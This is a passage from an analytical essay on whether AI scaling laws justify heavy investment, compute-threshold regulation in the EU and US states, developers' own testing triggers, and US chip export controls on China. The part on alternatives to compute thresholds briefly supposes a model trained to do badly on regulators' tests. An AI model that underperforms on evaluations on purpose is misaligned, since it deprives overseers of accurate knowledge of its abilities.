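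The large gains from reinforcement learning support her last point. But comparing an old large model with a new small one measures how much training recipes have improved, and is weak evidence on whether a large model with the new recipe would be better still. In 2026, after she wrote, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than before and its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, which suggests that pretraining at scale is not dying. Her argument works better as a warning against putting all the money into one method than as a case against scaling.

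In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson accept the scaling laws and argue from them, against the investors, that diminishing returns will bring cheap models close to the best ones. Suppose the leading company always has a hundred times as much compute as a smaller rival. On Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the rival's reducible loss is always about twice the leader's. If the leader's starts at 0.25, the rival's is about 0.5, and the gap is about 0.25. After both increase their compute a thousandfold, the gap shrinks to about 0.09.

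This would be bad for investors but good for nearly everyone else, because low prices would pass most of the benefit to customers. The argument depends on a small gap in loss meaning a small gap in usefulness. That may not hold, since the few tokens that decide a hard problem barely affect the average loss. The argument also covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, which excludes reinforcement learning. In late 2026 the best downloadable models were still some months behind the leading closed ones, and customers were paying billions for that lead. Anthropic's weak third quarter is more consistent with the paper, since customers seem to have switched quickly when a rival's model was better. If a lead lasts only a few months, the developer has to earn back its cost in that time.

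Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if models improve quickly, organisations take a long time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. A delay like this lowers the return on chips. At a 10% rate of return, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 62 cents today, while one that arrives in twenty years is worth 15 cents. The chips will also have worn out long before the twenty years are up.

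Anthropic's growth is probably strong evidence against slow diffusion in programming. But $67 billion a year is only about 0.06% of world output, so the rest of the economy could still be adopting AI slowly. Many of the companies paying for AI may also still be experimenting with it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most industries even if a few industries spend enough to keep the developers growing.

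### A good bet for whom?

An investment can make sense for a company and still be wasteful overall. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 300, and each can spend either 20 or 100 on compute. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally. If one spends more, it gets 280 and the other gets 20. When both spend 20, each makes a profit of 130, but either could raise its profit to 180 by spending 100. When both spend 100, each makes only 50, but if one cut back to 20 on its own, it would make nothing.

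Companies describe their position in much the same way. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes the race to sell shares as a race for the money to secure chips, data centres and staff before the other company does. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves self-improving AI. A company in this position may be right to spend more because of what its competitors are doing, but it would have the same reason to spend if they were all mistaken about the value of scale. The argument that spending will continue because everyone is spending is also partly circular.

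But the example leaves out customers, who may gain more than the companies lose if the extra compute produces better models. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. If AI is similar, private investors could be spending too little from society's point of view, even if many of them lose money. We can't use a scaling law to determine whether this effect is larger than that of racing, which pushes spending above the best level for society.

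Some of the costs fall on people who are neither investors nor customers. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% that year, as AI data centres made memory chips scarce. The independent monitor of PJM, an electricity market that covers all or part of 13 American states, calculated that demand from data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for 2025–26. Households pay part of that cost through their electricity bills.

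Higher prices aren't necessarily a loss to society as a whole, because chip makers and power companies gain much of what buyers lose, and may respond by building more. Pollution from the power stations is a loss to society, as is harm from accidents and misuse. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 such risks, many of which have already hurt people. Those hurt include a Dutch person whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus covers AI's risks to the company's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else.

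For the worst outcomes, the difference between the damage a project causes and the loss its shareholders bear could be enormous. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a project carries a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, and the company behind it is worth $2 trillion. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $20 billion, so at least 90% of the expected damage doesn't enter into their decision. If the project would earn them $50 billion, it is attractive to them even though everyone else bears at least $180 billion of expected damage.

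Anthropic has some obligation to consider the other 90%. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", setting out the costs to others and what it has done about them. This would help outsiders judge whether the spending is worth it for the public, but the company would still make the decision.

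## Do scaling laws justify regulating models by training compute?

A company that trains a very large model decides for itself how much risk to impose on other people, unless the law gives somebody else a say. Several governments have passed laws that do this, and most rely on a compute threshold, a level of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. These duties may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious accidents.

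A developer can work out in advance whether a planned model will cross the threshold. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of training text needs

6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just above the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on the same text would take about 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the EU normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A model with 1 trillion parameters would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

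Outsiders can check a training compute figure from the hardware used. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would keep about 53,000 of these chips busy for a week, which a cloud provider would notice without seeing the model or its data. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers how to estimate compute from either the model's architecture or the hardware.

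Scaling laws give regulators a reason to consider training compute, because more compute lowers a model's loss and a lower loss tends to bring more capability. But they don't show where to put the threshold. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, including the increase from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### The argument for a threshold

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 proposal for governing the most capable models, explained the reasoning for a compute threshold in two appendices. It aimed to regulate only models that could do harm so serious that punishing someone afterwards would be too late. Developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply to them, so the test can't depend on how the finished model behaves. Nobody has a reliable way to predict which models will be dangerous, but compute is known in advance and correlates with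 how many things a model can do and how well. The proposal therefore suggested covering any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP".

The second appendix bases the correlation on scaling laws, but states that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on particular tasks. This partly supports the proposal, because regulators would have little need to test a model if they could predict its dangerous abilities from its loss curve. They need to test larger models because these are generally more capable in ways that nobody can specify beforehand.

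Another option in the proposal was to compare each new model with the most capable one known to be safe. Regulators would then have to judge whether a better algorithm or dataset made the new model riskier, which is hard to do before training. A compute threshold is simpler, and developers with enough money for the compute can probably also afford the paperwork. But efficiency gains make a fixed threshold outdated, so the proposal suggested lowering it by a formula, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. The proposal described none of its options as fully satisfying.

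In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10²⁶ threshold survives in state law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's.

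### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | None | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Transparency reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
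| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 (mostly from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits for large developers |

Under the current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

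The lower figure of 10²³ is looser still. It is roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and Commission experts checked it against eight small models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reports that an earlier draft used 10²². A model that only transcribes speech is exempt however much compute it used, and a versatile model below the threshold may still be covered.

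Since August 2, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

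Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of California's law and New York's amended one. In California, every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that the state's technology department must also recommend each year whether to change the definitions. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and The Paypers reported in November 2026 that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. In Illinois, compute from both the original training run and any material modifications counts toward the threshold, according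 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The revenue tests exempt small companies, but a company's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions. A start-up with wealthy investors and no revenue could pay for that and still avoid the fuller duties.

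Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a tenth of the largest run's size within about 17 months. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

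Whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. They would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to keep covering models of the same ability, but raise it if they want to cover only the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler add that evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless could justify raising it, while a growing number of dangerous users could justify lowering it.

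### A first filter

Heim and Koessler make the best case for thresholds, and it is modest. They accept that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that it can still identify which models deserve a closer look. Regulators can then use the results to decide which safeguards to require.

Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide what needs a fuller risk assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a full assessment of the ecological risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create, although a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that size.

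The alternatives to compute are more closely related to risk but harder to use at this stage. Regulators can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. A company might also choose easy tests, or train a model to do badly on the ones regulators use. Compute is harder to fake, because a developer that uses less of it with the same training method gets a worse model. Estimates of risk are better still in principle, but a new technology has little history to base them on.

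Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions to depend on compute alone, such as protecting a model from theft during training, as long as developers can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. A biased hiring tool, for example, harms applicants whether it took 10²⁰ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

A filter of this kind relies on scaling laws much less than a forecast does. It only requires that models trained with far more compute be more likely to have dangerous abilities. Regulators don't need to know whether the exponent is 0.050 or 0.154, or at what loss a model learns to find software flaws.

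### Hooker's case against thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker, who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, expects thresholds in their current form to fail. She points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as its threshold, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

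She is right about the numbers, since no published scaling law singles out either of them. Legislators who present them as scientific findings overstate the evidence. But a filter needs a cut-off, and governments often have to choose one where there is no natural break.

Many of her examples are small models that beat large ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the thresholds are set in compute rather than parameters. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters as the small Llama, but training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took only about five times as much compute (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7 × 10²³). Even so, the model trained with less compute performed better.

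A more troubling example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, after her essay. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on maths and coding. It built R1 on its V3 model, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. This works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, a third of the EU's threshold. A regulator relying only on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would have missed one of the most capable models in the world. The Commission can designate models below the threshold to deal with cases like this, but only if officials notice them.

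Hooker also gives the example of two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike. This would be a serious flaw if the threshold determined which safeguards a developer needed, but it is harmless if the threshold only filters which models to test, because testing both should reveal the difference.

Her criticisms of how governments count compute are harder to answer. A product may combine several models, each below the threshold. A model that serves many languages needs more compute than one that serves a single language equally well, so a threshold can penalise developers for reaching more people. Developers could easily avoid the 2023 order's separate threshold for biology by keeping biological sequences below half of their training data. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold sixfold but did not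 seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

Hooker would rank models each year by an index that combines compute with tests of specific risks, and scrutinise the top 5% to 10%. The EU also uses a relative threshold to define the risk of poverty, an income below 60% of the median. A relative threshold would keep up with the technology automatically, and the tests would make the index a better guide to risk than compute alone. But if developers released 200 models in a year and 30 were dangerous, scrutinising the top 5% would miss at least 20 of the dangerous ones. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be scrutinised, because that would depend on its test results and on everyone else's models.

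### More compute after training

Both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the laws that followed it took shape when a model's abilities depended mainly on training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that developers can now get around this by using more compute when the model answers, known as inference compute. Models can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference, the calculation is

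24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute is only a tenth of the EU's threshold. The studies behind this rule give values from 0.5 to 1, not just 0.7, so the equivalent training compute could be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

This much inference would be too expensive for a company to use on every question from millions of customers, but someone with a few important questions could afford it, such as a criminal looking for one flaw in a bank's software. If the model has 90 billion parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer, each answer takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Multiplying that by 10,000 gives 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is still only about 1/550,000 of the compute used to train the model.

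Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase. Extra inference is most useful when someone can check the answer, as in maths and programming, so it may help more with hacking than with designing a pathogen, which requires laboratory tests. Ord was writing when pretraining seemed to be stalling, and the loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen faster than before. Training compute therefore still matters, but a threshold based on it now covers less of what makes a model capable.

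Adding inference to the total wouldn't easily solve the problem, because a regulator can classify a model once, but its inference compute depends on who is using it and for what. Ord considers a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of extra inference, though he thinks this would make the rules more complicated and less clear. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that hackers can also use freely downloadable models, which extra inference brings closer to the best closed ones. An agent that scans many databases and tries many exploits can do far more than the model inside it could do alone. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), much of the recent literature treats training compute as a useful first screen that needs to be paired with separate rules for inference.

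Developers can also get more capability for less training compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes another 5 × 10²² FLOP. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, say the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic data. The small model's total is therefore about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a tenth of the Act's threshold. The recitals don't mention the compute used to train the larger model, which may have been a hundred times the small model's total.

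Developers can also repeat the process. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program played against itself, using a slow search through possible moves to improve on its first guesses. DeepMind then trained the program's neural network to predict the moves the search had found, which improved its first guesses, and started again. In this way, the model permanently keeps improvements that at first required extra inference compute.

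These methods have weakened Heim and Koessler's case for having regulators count only pretraining compute. Their reasons were that scaling laws describe only pretraining and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute. Since then, developers such as OpenAI have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. The EU's broader count now seems better, although scaling laws support it less.

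It still has a gap for modified models. Someone who modifies an existing model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, another company could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP for further training without becoming a provider, even though that is about the amount that triggers the systemic-risk rules for a new model.

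### What a crude proxy can justify

Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger cheaper and less final requirements. The Bayes criterion shows why. In these invented figures, the required chance of danger is the first cost divided by the sum of the two:

| Measure | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost of going without it if the model is dangerous | Required chance of danger |
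|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | $0.1 million | $19.9 million | 0.5% |
| Test the model and report the results | $10 million | $490 million | 2% |
| Ban the model | $20 billion | $30 billion | 40% |

Suppose 5% of models above the threshold are dangerous. Notification and testing are clearly worthwhile, but a ban isn't, because 19 times out of 20 it would destroy something valuable for no benefit. To justify a ban, the harm prevented by blocking a dangerous model would have to be at least 19 times the value lost by blocking a harmless one, or $380 billion in this example. Some people expect harm on that scale, but they need evidence about the harm itself, which a compute figure can't provide.

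The chance of danger below the threshold matters just as much. If it is 0.1%, the burden of requiring developers of those models even to notify regulators would outweigh the benefit, and the threshold separates the two groups well. If extra inference and distillation raise it to 3%, regulators should test those models too, and the threshold is too high or measures the wrong thing. Critics therefore have to show that models on both sides of the threshold are about equally likely to be dangerous to defeat the filter argument, and the fact that small models are sometimes dangerous is not enough to show that.

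The evidence suggests that a compute threshold is a useful filter only when models differ greatly in training compute. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled the leading models with a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and better training methods keep increasing what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. But nobody has matched the best models of the day with 10²¹ FLOP. A regulator can reasonably ignore models trained with a thousandth of the threshold, but a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP deserves nearly as much attention as one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵.

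### Developers' own triggers

AI companies adopted their own compute triggers before most of these laws existed. They generally used "effective compute", which counts improvements in algorithms as well as increases in training compute. If a developer doubles its training compute and makes its algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to account for progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests at every twofold increase, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

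These intervals came from scaling laws, under which multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts loss by the same percentage. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the intervals correspond to cuts of about 7%, 3% and 9%. A company that tests this often should catch a new ability soon after it appears, if abilities depend mainly on loss.

Heim and Koessler point out that the usefulness of effective compute depends on the performance measure used to calculate it. A trigger based on pretraining loss would not have prompted new tests for o1, which was much more capable than GPT-4o but had about the same loss. Test scores would have reflected the improvement, but they are harder to predict and easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler therefore thought effective compute was suitable for companies' internal use but not for regulation.

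Anthropic moved away from the original rule in stages. In October 2024 it kept the factor of four but tied it to automated tests in risky areas, and it began to require a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The February 2026 version relies on risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and it drops an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if the company's safeguards fell behind. Regular reports can cover improvements from any source, including reinforcement learning. During a months-long training run, though, compute is still a convenient way to decide when to stop and test, because the developer always knows how much it has used.

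## Do scaling laws justify subsidising compute or denying it to rivals?

Governments measure compute by country as well as by model because they see it as a source of economic and military power. A government can improve its position by adding to its own compute, as Britain and the European Union plan to do, or by keeping chips from a rival, as the United States has tried to do with China since October 2022.

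On Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the ratio between two developers' reducible losses depends only on the ratio of their compute. Doubling your own compute therefore has the same relative effect as halving your rival's, since either lowers the ratio of your reducible loss to your rival's by about 10%. A scaling law can't determine which policy a government should choose, because subsidies leave the world with more computing, while export controls leave it with less and require enforcement.

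### How the US restricts chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. The bureau justified this by citing concerns about weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, surveillance and China's aim of surpassing American military power.

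When deciding which chips to cover, the bureau worried that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use less powerful chips to train large AI systems. It scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. The 2023 rule also considers performance relative to the chip's size, so that buyers can't get around the limit by combining many smaller chips.

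The bureau came closest to citing scaling laws in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It wrote that AI might keep improving as developers "increase the scale and efficiency of their models", and that better models would help malicious actors build weapons and carry out cyberattacks. The rule would have capped the computing power many foreign companies could buy. The caps were one generation behind what the bureau thought the most advanced models required, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

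In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to the compliance research firm Kharon, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries. These objections concern the policy's effects, so someone who fully accepts the scaling laws could make them.

The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then partly relaxed the controls on China. Officials previously expected to refuse applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, but since January they have considered them case by case. The new limit is a score of 21,000, more than four times the 2023 figure. Sales of each chip to China can't exceed half of its sales to American customers, and exporters must show that they won't delay any American order. The bureau's goal was purely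 relative, to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. In May the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are located. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* (2026) explains that this requirement dates from 2023 and remained in force after the decision to drop the Diffusion rule.

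On November 16 the bureau issued a 132-page rule aimed at foreign data centres that rent out American chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern "to train advanced SI models" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). Exporters also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

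The US is willing to consider allowing H200 sales to China while trying to stop Chinese companies from secretly renting chips in Malaysia. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to control how much compute China gets, because a licence lets officials set the quantity and check the buyer.

### What is a ninefold lead worth?

The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had earlier put the lead at ten times and growing.

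Suppose each country used all its compute to train one model with the same recipe. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the American model, trained with nine times the compute, would have a reducible loss about 29% lower than the Chinese model's (9^−0.154 ≈ 0.71). If the Chinese model had Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, the American one would have a loss of about 1.87.

In practice, companies train models, and countries don't pool their chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its reducible loss 18% lower. This is a modest advantage in a single model, though it could matter on the hardest tasks.

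A country with more compute can also run more copies of its models and more experiments. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold lead in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide among many workers. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The table applies this relationship to other leads.

| Compute lead | Reduction in one model's reducible loss | Research speed | Copies of the same model |
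|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 10% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3.5 to 1 | 18% | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 9 to 1 | 29% | 3.1 times | 9 times |

The lead in copies could be larger than nine to one. If the US had nine units of compute and China had one, and each used half a unit for research, the US would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. Parrack suggests that the US could then field several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

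Scaling laws for loss don't describe either of these effects, which depend on what AI workers can do and how much other work there is. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, models an economy in which AI can do any human job as

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is human labour and M is the labour of machines. Suppose two countries each have 10 units of human labour, and AI adds 1 unit in one and 9 in the other. The totals are 11 and 19, so a ninefold lead in AI means only 73% more labour. If AI adds 100 and 900 units, the totals are 110 and 910, and the leader has more than eight times as much. A compute lead is therefore worth far more if AI can replace most workers, and whether that will happen is a question about premise 3, the link from loss to capability.

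The government also can't direct most of this compute. Private companies own it and rent much of it to customers, some of them abroad. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US could not.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

If compute matters as much as the controls assume, Chinese models should trail American ones. They do, but estimates of the gap vary:

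- Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind after testing it in April.
- A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.
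- The gap in performance has "effectively closed", according to Stanford's AI Index, which gave Anthropic's best model a lead of 2.7% in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026)).

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figure. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as high was from 93 days earlier. American companies may have reached that score sooner with unreleased models.

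An overall score can also hide a larger gap in the abilities that worry governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that an earlier Kimi model performed "significantly below" the leading models on cyber tasks. The gap may matter less for ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

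The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, so the leaders gain the equivalent of 15 times as much compute each year. By this rough calculation, if the leaders have 3.5 times as much compute as a lab with equally good methods, the lab should trail by about five and a half months (0.46 years, since 15^0.46 is about 3.5). If they have nine times as much, it should trail by about ten months.

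The measured gaps of three to eight months are close to the first figure, so China's progress doesn't show that compute no longer matters. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores reinforcement learning and assumes labs divide their compute the same way. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot, so chips alone are not enough to keep up.

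### Have the controls worked?

Defenders of export controls can point out that China's developers are short of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on these chips, not money. China can't easily make its own advanced chips, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has lower yields and worse performance than Taiwan's TSMC, which relies on machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, can build.

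Hardware controls should matter more as the chips a country can't buy improve. CNAS, a Washington think tank, forecast that developers limited to older chips could face a roughly tenfold disadvantage by 2027. That forecast assumed the old limits would remain, so the decision to consider H200 sales weakens it.

A shortage of chips may also slow improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that most compute spending at AI labs goes on experiments, including tests of whether a new algorithm works at scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this by treating compute as the main constraint on better algorithms, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in the length of tasks AI can do. The model would no longer apply if AI systems could speed up research without more compute.

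Critics reply that the US lead has other causes. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and Astral Codex Ten says China has no equivalent. Nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, so the nine-to-one ratio doesn't show how much the controls achieved. Enforcement has also been weak. Since 2024, US officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

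Scarcity may have pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rule. Critics of the controls say this shows that a good lab can manage with less compute. Defenders say it shows that the 2022 rule was too loose, since it allowed sales of the H800, which the 2023 rule restricted.

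Distillation also lets Chinese companies benefit from American compute without buying chips. Anthropic, which competes with them, wants the government to disrupt "distillation attacks" as well as tighten the export rules. Parrack adds that China could erase much of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters. If so, better security at American labs might protect the lead more cheaply than further chip restrictions, which would make premise 5, that no alternative is better, false.

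Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that efficiency gains affect the controls in two ways. Over time, more developers can reach any given level of performance (the "access effect"), but every developer can also do more with its existing compute (the "performance effect"). If efficiency improves threefold a year, a country with a ninth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model in two years without buying more chips, but by then the leader can build a better one. Peter Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that continued efficiency gains may make it impossible for governments to monitor all the relevant compute.

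The controls are therefore much better suited to delaying China than to permanently denying it a particular capability. A delay could still be valuable if it gave defenders time to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that even small performance gains might "unlock" valuable or dangerous abilities. But if the most important abilities are already common, delaying the next model by a few months achieves little.

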